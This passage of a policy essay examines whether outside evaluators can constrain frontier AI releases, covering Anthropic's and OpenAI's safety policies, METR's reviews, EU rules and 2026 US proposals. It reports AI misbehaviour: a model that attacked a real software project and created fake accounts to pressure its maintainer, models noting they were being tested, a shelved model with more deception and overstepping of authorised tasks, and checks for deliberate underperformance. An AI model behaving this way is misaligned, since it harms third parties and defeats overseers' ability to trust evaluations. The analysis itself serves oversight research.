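The best argument for comply-or-explain is that it allows more ambitious recommendations. A mandatory rule has to suit nearly every company, so regulators may lower the standard to accommodate unusual cases. If those companies can explain a departure instead, regulators can ask more of everyone else. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, made this argument in a 2015 speech. Bischoff added that 94% of companies had met all the code's provisions,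 or all but one or two, in 2014.

Flexibility also helps with temporary problems. In the 2025 review, nine companies departed from the provision on audit committees, mostly for a short time while their boards were changing. A strict rule might have forced them to appoint someone unsuitable in a hurry.

The people who write the recommendations can also learn from the exceptions. If many companies give the same convincing reason for a departure, the recommendation probably needs changing. Arcot and colleagues used the explanations to find provisions where flexibility had little value. Companies that departed from the two provisions on the number and independence of non-executive directors more often gave no reason than a specific one. At least 95% of companies already complied with these provisions, so the researchers suggested that making them compulsory would lose little.

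These benefits depend on recommendations being specific enough for outsiders to tell when someone has departed from them. Anyone can check whether a chair has served more than nine years, but it is much harder to tell whether directors have promoted a company's "desired culture", as one of the code's principles requires. The FRC found in 2025 that most companies wrote about this without describing what their directors had done. An AI evaluator that advised a developer to "proceed with caution" would invite the same kind of answer. It would get a more useful answer by recommending that the developer keep a model off the market until its safeguards had passed a named test.

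Someone also has to understand the explanation and be able to act on a bad one. Investors can do both when a departure from the code threatens their own money, as the GlaxoSmithKline vote suggests, but they are badly placed to do so when other people bear most of the risk.

### A safety finding whose costs fall on outsiders

Suppose an external evaluator finds that a model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, and recommends that the developer withhold it. The developer releases the model and explains that its board "considered the finding carefully and is satisfied with the safeguards". Arcot and colleagues would have classed this as a general explanation. A hospital reading it could not tell whether the board had any evidence that the safeguards worked.

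The developer's shareholders might not ask for that evidence. They would share in the revenue from the release, while hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm from an attack, such as cancelled operations. Those patients have no vote at the company's annual meeting. Shareholders could lose money if victims sued or a government banned the model, but these losses are uncertain, and a shareholder usually cannot lose more than the value of the shares.

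Investors with broad holdings have more reason to care, because an index fund that holds shares in the developer may also hold shares in the insurers and other businesses that would bear the losses from an attack. The fund should therefore want the developer to take those losses into account. But a fund with stakes in thousands of companies is unlikely to have staff who can assess a hacking evaluation, and it will have even less chance of influencing the developer's decision if the developer explains it after the release.

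Timing is also a serious problem. Morrison's shareholders could demand new directors after the profit warnings and hope to recover some of their losses. But an explanation in an annual report would come too late for an AI model that the developer has already released, especially if anyone can download it and the developer cannot take it back. The developer would have to publish its explanation before release, early enough for someone to respond.

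Publishing everything could also be dangerous, because attackers may learn what to do from the evidence behind a finding. The developer could give the full explanation to a public body with technical staff and publish a version without the dangerous details. The published version should still identify the finding, the safeguards and the tests they passed, so that researchers and customers can challenge an obviously weak claim.

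The public body would also need the power to reject an explanation that does not address the finding and to delay the release until it gets a better one. Judges do part of this when they review the EPA's reasons for departing from its science panel's advice, but usually years later. A disclosure duty such as the one OpenAI proposed in 2026 would raise the same question of who can act on an inadequate answer.

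Without such a body, a duty to explain would still have some value. A developer that said its safeguards had passed a particular test would have a written claim on record before anyone was hurt, and a court or regulator could later check it. That might deter an outright lie, but a developer could avoid much of the risk by keeping its explanation vague.

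## What outside evaluators' findings can do to AI developers now

An outside evaluator that finds that an AI model exceeds a capability threshold cannot, on its own authority, stop the developer from releasing it. As of December 2026, company policies treat such findings as advice, and the law mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic can leave an evaluator's disagreement unanswered, whereas a London-listed company must at least explain why it departs from the governance code.

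### Anthropic's rules on outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on what its models can do, which thresholds it has crossed, and whether the benefits justify the risks. Staff draft the report and collect comments, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, but need both bodies to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

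An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review of any report. Without such a request, no outsider has to check a conclusion that a model is under the threshold, which is where a developer's mistake would be most dangerous.

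The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. The trust must approve the choice, so the executives whose work is under review cannot pick a reviewer alone, unlike the EPA's administrator, who can pick the air-quality committee. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report and may publish criticism if they leave out confidential information.

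Reviewers get the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board sees the report but has not promised to. Reviewers must give reasons if they disagree with a key claim, but the policy does not require Anthropic to reply. The report explains Anthropic's reasoning, but it is written before reviewers can object to it.

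Anthropic calls outside review an experiment and wants the reviewers' judgments to influence its staff and the public. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company's stricter first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would prefer third parties to decide for all frontier developers which safety arguments are adequate, but it has not given them that power over itself in the meantime.

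### When METR disagreed

METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, has tested this arrangement twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found the argument inadequate because it relied on a small internal survey that provided little evidence about risk, and in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

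METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated the changes. The review seems to have improved Anthropic's reasoning, but it gave the company no reason to withdraw a model it had already released.

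The August report was a harder case. AI progress at twice its earlier pace can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

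In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR was doubting Anthropic's answer more than contradicting it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

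METR also published a broader study of Anthropic that day. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

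If a finding on this threshold were binding, it would matter a great deal whether an evaluator reported 1.9 or 2.1, even though the evidence cannot distinguish between them.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's work may have influenced the decision, since its staff had been at Anthropic since August. But before METR published, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

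That basis makes it unclear whether the next outside review is mandatory. The policy requires one when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On a literal reading, the company could be over the threshold without having a model that triggers the review.

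Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans at that point include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats, and attempting ambitious security projects. It has committed to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

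On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was a far bigger step than METR's review could have required. Anthropic made the decision itself, and it can resume releases without any evaluator's agreement.

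### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a "critical" threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

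A new framework may well be better than the old one, but the timing shows a weakness in outside findings that depend on a developer's own threshold, because the developer can change it during the assessment. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, one week before the date its August report covered. The company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if only AI prevented a slowdown. This is defensible, because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

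OpenAI has begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first "embedded" assessors. They are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, not to approve releases. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

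*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the delay applies to a threshold finding, the developer might release the model before the public learns of the finding. A rule could prevent this by allowing the delay only while the model stays off the market.

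OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers, including OpenAI, should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Such documents would give an outside evaluator definite claims to test, but they would still be the developer's own arguments.

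Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also leaves the decision to the company, whose governance body judges whether a model's safety case is good enough for general release. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could end up operating outside the companies' control. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to take part in the next assessment.

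### What the law adds

GovAI observes that company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state laws largely require developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither gives outside evaluators the power to stop a release.

SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. If a company promised in that framework to obtain an outside review, skipping the review could be an offence. But Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier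 Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. California probably couldn't fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

European rules give outsiders a larger role. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code lets developers decide what to do about the results.

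Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand information, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ultimately restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

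The alert is still advisory, since the Commission does not have to look into it. The Commission also chooses the panel's members. Even so, an alert goes to a public authority that can overrule the developer, whereas METR's reviews go to the developer and the public. This is the existing route most like the FDA's relationship with its panels.

### A test that went wrong and a release that did not happen

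In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and reported that no harm had resulted. In the institute's replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret.

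Anthropic responded publicly to the government evaluator's finding that month, which its scaling policy did not require it to do. It published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On October 9, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The institute's finding may not have been the cause, since Anthropic announced the suspension after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on other websites.

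The institute reported an incident but did not find that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Admitting that a model behaved badly is much easier for a developer than withholding the model, so Anthropic's frankness is weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that blocked a release. The episode is also a minor reason not to give evaluators unchecked authority, because the institute's own test exposed a stranger's software project to attack.

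On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

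The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a costly negative result. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so there was no outside finding for it to accept or override. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A capability threshold creates a sharper conflict between safety and commercial interest, because the ability that makes a model dangerous, such as skill at finding software flaws, may also make it more valuable.

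### How far to trust a finding

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much work a well-informed finding can take. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. An evaluator with only a few days of ordinary access to a finished model could not have estimated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

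Anthropic gave METR deep access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important redactions existed. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR similarly disclosed that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report explicitly noted.

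Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was assessing. But readers have to take much of the argument on trust. They could check the FDA's dispute over eteplirsen against the published memos, but they cannot see the redacted evidence here, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations. A public authority with access to the full report could check it without giving the details to competitors. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this purpose.

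Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its measurements, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). This approach is reasonable with a cooperative company, but a dishonest one could give false answers.

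Brundage and colleagues address this problem by grading audits into four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The grade would help whoever receives a finding decide how much weight to give it. A low grade should count most heavily against a reassuring result, because an evaluator with poor access can easily miss a dangerous ability. Limited access matters much less if the evaluator sees the model complete a prohibited task.

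Even a good finding can quickly go out of date. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. By November 9, Anthropic had issued the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2.

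## Two 2026 proposals for US law: an advisory evaluator and an evaluator whose finding triggers enforcement

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a US federal law that would give outside evaluators a formal role. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal would advise developers, who could still release a model after an adverse finding. Under Anthropic's proposal, an adverse finding would let a government agency seek fines or a ban on further releases. Neither proposal is law. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July combines an evaluator whose findings are mostly advisory with an emergency power to stop a model.

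### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that already tests some models before release under voluntary partnerships. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.

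CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains. It could recommend further safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. In effect, the findings would be advisory, with a comply-or-explain rule. The blueprint does not say whether the developer must publish its response before the release, and it gives nobody the power to reject an inadequate response.

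Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, as it acquires the people and equipment to carry them out. OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI in steps and learning from each one, and it prefers several sources of expertise to a "single institutional gatekeeper". These concerns are reasonable, since an understaffed office with a veto could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

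The blueprint also says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with letting the developer decide on each release. OpenAI answers that CAISI's findings would inform elected officials, who could then change the rules. But a new rule would probably come too late for the model that prompted it.

Two other parts of the blueprint would put some pressure on developers. Courts could still hold a developer liable for severe harm, and a developer that had ignored a written warning from CAISI might struggle to defend itself. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, though, the purchasing rule requires only an evaluation, not a good result, so a model with a bad report could still qualify.

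Mowshowitz thought the blueprint exceeded expectations but warned that the implementation details would matter a lot (*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Congress has started on the first step. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### The missing stop and the missed deadline

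Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote a line-by-line markup of the blueprint that borrows its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan concluded that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and compared CAISI's role to that of a "well-funded government red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

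Khan accepts that publicity and liability would be workable for most of what the blueprint covers. They are weakest against catastrophes. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, a lawsuit afterwards would not undo the harm, and publishing CAISI's warning would not have prevented the release.

The deadline rule makes this worse because developers would be most likely to go ahead without a finding when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI's specialists could test two models within a 60-day deadline and three developers submitted models in the same week, one could go ahead without a finding. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, which would have to cover secure computing and experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

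Khan instead proposes a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline. The developer would not gain from the delay, and CAISI could not hold up a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The clock should also stop while the developer owes CAISI access or answers, just as the EU's medicines agency stops its clock while it waits for a company. Otherwise a developer could use up the 60 days by cooperating slowly.

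OpenAI's default of automatic permission still has some merit. Khan agrees that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release. Automatic permission is fairly easy to defend for a minor update to a model that CAISI has already tested, but much harder to defend for a new model whose predecessor came close to a capability threshold. Congress could set a different default for each.

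### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It focuses on biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

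Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. This is close to Anthropic's voluntary policy on outside review, but a bad review could now have legal consequences. In one of the enforcement options that Anthropic describes, a government agency could seek remedies for any of four violations:

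1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards in place.

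The remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the developer might have to restrict models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, says this authority would go beyond current law and the bills then before Congress.

The fourth violation depends on a finding about risk, so an evaluator's finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold would not be enough. In its November review of Anthropic, METR questioned the company's answer on the threshold but agreed that the risk was low, so its findings would not have established a violation.

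Asking about risk has one clear advantage, since the evaluator would have to examine the safeguards along with the model.

### How the finding becomes a trigger

Anthropic lists several optional safeguards against government overreach. One, "cabined discretion", would let the agency seek remedies only for the listed violations, not on the basis of its own assessment of risk. If the agency's scientists thought a model was dangerous, but the developer and a competent evaluator had both found the risk acceptable, the agency could not act on its scientists' view. It would have to show that the evaluator had a conflict of interest, lacked the necessary skills, or had too little time or access.

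An adverse finding by the evaluator would therefore allow the agency to act but not require it to, since the framework says only that the agency "may" pursue remedies. A favourable finding would usually prevent the agency from acting.

So the agency could reject a favourable finding only on procedural grounds, but would be free not to act on an adverse one. This is backwards if warnings should be harder to override than clearances, as the eteplirsen and patisiran cases suggest. Anthropic has a reason for the restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), an essay published with the framework. Officials who can replace a whole air-quality committee might well misuse a power to ban a company's product. Even so, the law could let an agency that doubted a favourable finding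 order a second evaluation, without letting it ban the model on its own opinion.

Another optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. The judge might not have to measure the danger, because the fourth violation is the evaluator's finding itself. The court could check that the evaluator had made that finding and was fit to make it, then decide whether a fine or a ban was justified. The scheme would also be more likely to survive the constitutional limits on private regulators, because the agency could choose not to sue and the court could refuse a remedy.

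Litigation takes time, as the air-quality cases showed. For imminent risks, Anthropic suggests a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A remedy that expired before the court ruled would favour the developer, so the period would have to be long enough for judges to examine technical evidence.

The framework would probably also make developers less candid. A company that wrote "significant risk" in its own report would supply the evidence for a case against itself. Anthropic's proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements, but a developer could often choose milder words without lying.

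Another weakness is that a dangerous model could already be on the market when the evaluator issues its finding. The framework requires regular independent reviews but does not say that a review must be complete before each release, and the ordinary ban covers only "further" models. In the essay, Amodei compares the proposed system to US aviation regulation, which is stricter because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it.

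### Evaluator shopping

Anthropic acknowledges that companies may engage in "evaluator shopping", looking for the evaluator who will ask least of them and judge them most generously. Suppose five organisations are qualified to assess a model, and four of them would find a significant risk. A developer that knew which one was lenient could choose it every time, while random assignment would produce that evaluator only one time in five. The choice would matter more under cabined discretion, because one favourable finding could keep the agency from acting.

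Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Developers might also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one client's fees. The agency could act against a developer that hired an unsuitable evaluator, since that is the second violation on the list.

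Rating evaluators on their reasoning is better than rating them on how often they find a problem, because the latter would reward whatever answer the agency wanted. The agency that does the rating would still gain influence over who gets the work. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature field does not yet exist.

### The FRONTIER Act

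The bill introduced in July is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It is a stand-alone measure drawn from the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

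The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place its heaviest duties on developers that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development during the previous three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, which the developer would have to forward to the department.

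This exchange improves on the rule for London-listed companies because the expert who made the recommendation assesses the response. But the bill would require the developer to publish only a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report, not its own reply or the verifier's opinion of that reply. A developer that skipped a required step could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Rejecting a recommendation is not a listed violation, although later regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances.

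The bill also gives verifiers part of the decision. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two verifiers could agree on all the evidence of danger and still reach opposite conclusions.

If a verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last no more than 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order would stay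 in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

Unlike the agency in Anthropic's proposal under cabined discretion, the Secretary could act without an adverse finding from a verifier. The Secretary could also ignore a referral, even one warning of imminent catastrophe. The bill requires written reasons for an order and notice to Congress within three days, but it requires no reasons for deciding against an order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, so a warning would not necessarily stay secret.

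The bill addresses evaluator shopping by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to carry out its recommendations. This would give verifiers a reason to report their doubts. It is a weaker protection than random assignment, because the developer would still choose the verifier and the penalty might come only after something had gone wrong. The department could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, which would be a useful addition to Anthropic's framework.

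### Private verifiers and state laws

All these plans include licensed private evaluators in some form. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors for periodic reviews, while Amodei would accept either a government evaluator or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Khan doubts that a private market is necessary. Such markets help when there are more assessments than a government can handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could be faster to set up and would not depend on fees from the companies it assessed.

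Khan is probably right about independence from companies. But the health and air-quality panels show how exposed a government body can be to politicians. Private verifiers would be somewhat harder to replace all at once, though the Commerce Department would control their licences.

The private system would also take a long time to start. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued a licence on the day it finished the rules, 18 months could pass before a developer had to hire anyone. The duty would not begin at all unless an organisation qualified for a licence.

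The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. The bill sets no later effective date for this part, although large developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks it requires. State protections could therefore end before the federal ones worked. Khan warned of the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, which also calls for federal law to displace state rules. Anthropic opposes displacing state law unless Congress passes something at least as strong as its framework.

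A safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, objected to the draft for a different reason, calling the overriding of state AI rules a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The July bill blocks a narrower range of state laws than the draft did, but its ban has no end date, while the draft's would have lasted three years.

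### Amodei's November outline and the charge of capture

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as releases, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit.

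The outline is an essay, not a bill. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for it outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

It is fair to be suspicious when companies propose the laws that will govern them. The heaviest duties in these proposals would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and companies of similar size, which weakens the usual complaint that costly rules keep out small competitors. A start-up would escape most of these duties until it grew, though Khan points out that the cost of audits and evaluations could then make it harder to enter the frontier.

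Control over the tests is a more serious concern. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers, using some of their data, to develop ways to measure AI's progress in improving itself. In Khan's words, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." CAISI can hardly avoid using the companies' expertise. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently validated, and keep the final say over their content. The same precautions would suit the FRONTIER Act, under which each verifier would propose its own methods to the department.

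None of these plans is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. He sees this as an opportunity for a narrower law (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

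### The three detailed proposals compared

The table applies the seven opening questions to the two companies' proposals and the House bill. It assumes Congress adopts Anthropic's optional safeguards of limited discretion and court enforcement.

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | Congress names CAISI in the law | The developer, with random assignment possible | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
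| Who frames the question? | Congress and CAISI, with industry helping to develop some methods | Congress: is there a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards? | Congress: do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk? |
| Who may override an adverse finding? | The developer | The agency, by not suing, or a court, by refusing a remedy | The developer, or the Commerce Secretary if the risk is imminent |
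| On what grounds? | Any | Any for the agency, if it treats developers consistently | Any |
| Who must give reasons? | The developer, in public | Nobody, if the agency does not act | The developer, to the verifier; the Secretary only for issuing an order |
| Who reviews the override? | Nobody before release | No stated review if the agency does not act | No stated review if the Secretary does not act |
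| What happens on silence? | If CAISI is late, the developer may release | A missing evaluation is a violation, but the agency need not act | Without an order the model stays available, and existing orders lapse |

OpenAI's blueprint is the weakest of the three at stopping a dangerous release, but the only one that expressly requires a public reply to the evaluator's findings. Congress could add that duty to either of the other plans without giving anyone a new power to ban models. It could also require the agency or the Secretary to explain, by a fixed date, any decision not to act on a warning.

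## Why a developer overriding its evaluator differs from an agency overriding its panel

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model after an adverse finding, much as the law let the FDA approve aducanumab after an adverse vote. But the FDA does not sell the drugs it approves. A developer that overrides its evaluator earns the revenue from the release, while people outside the company face most of the danger.

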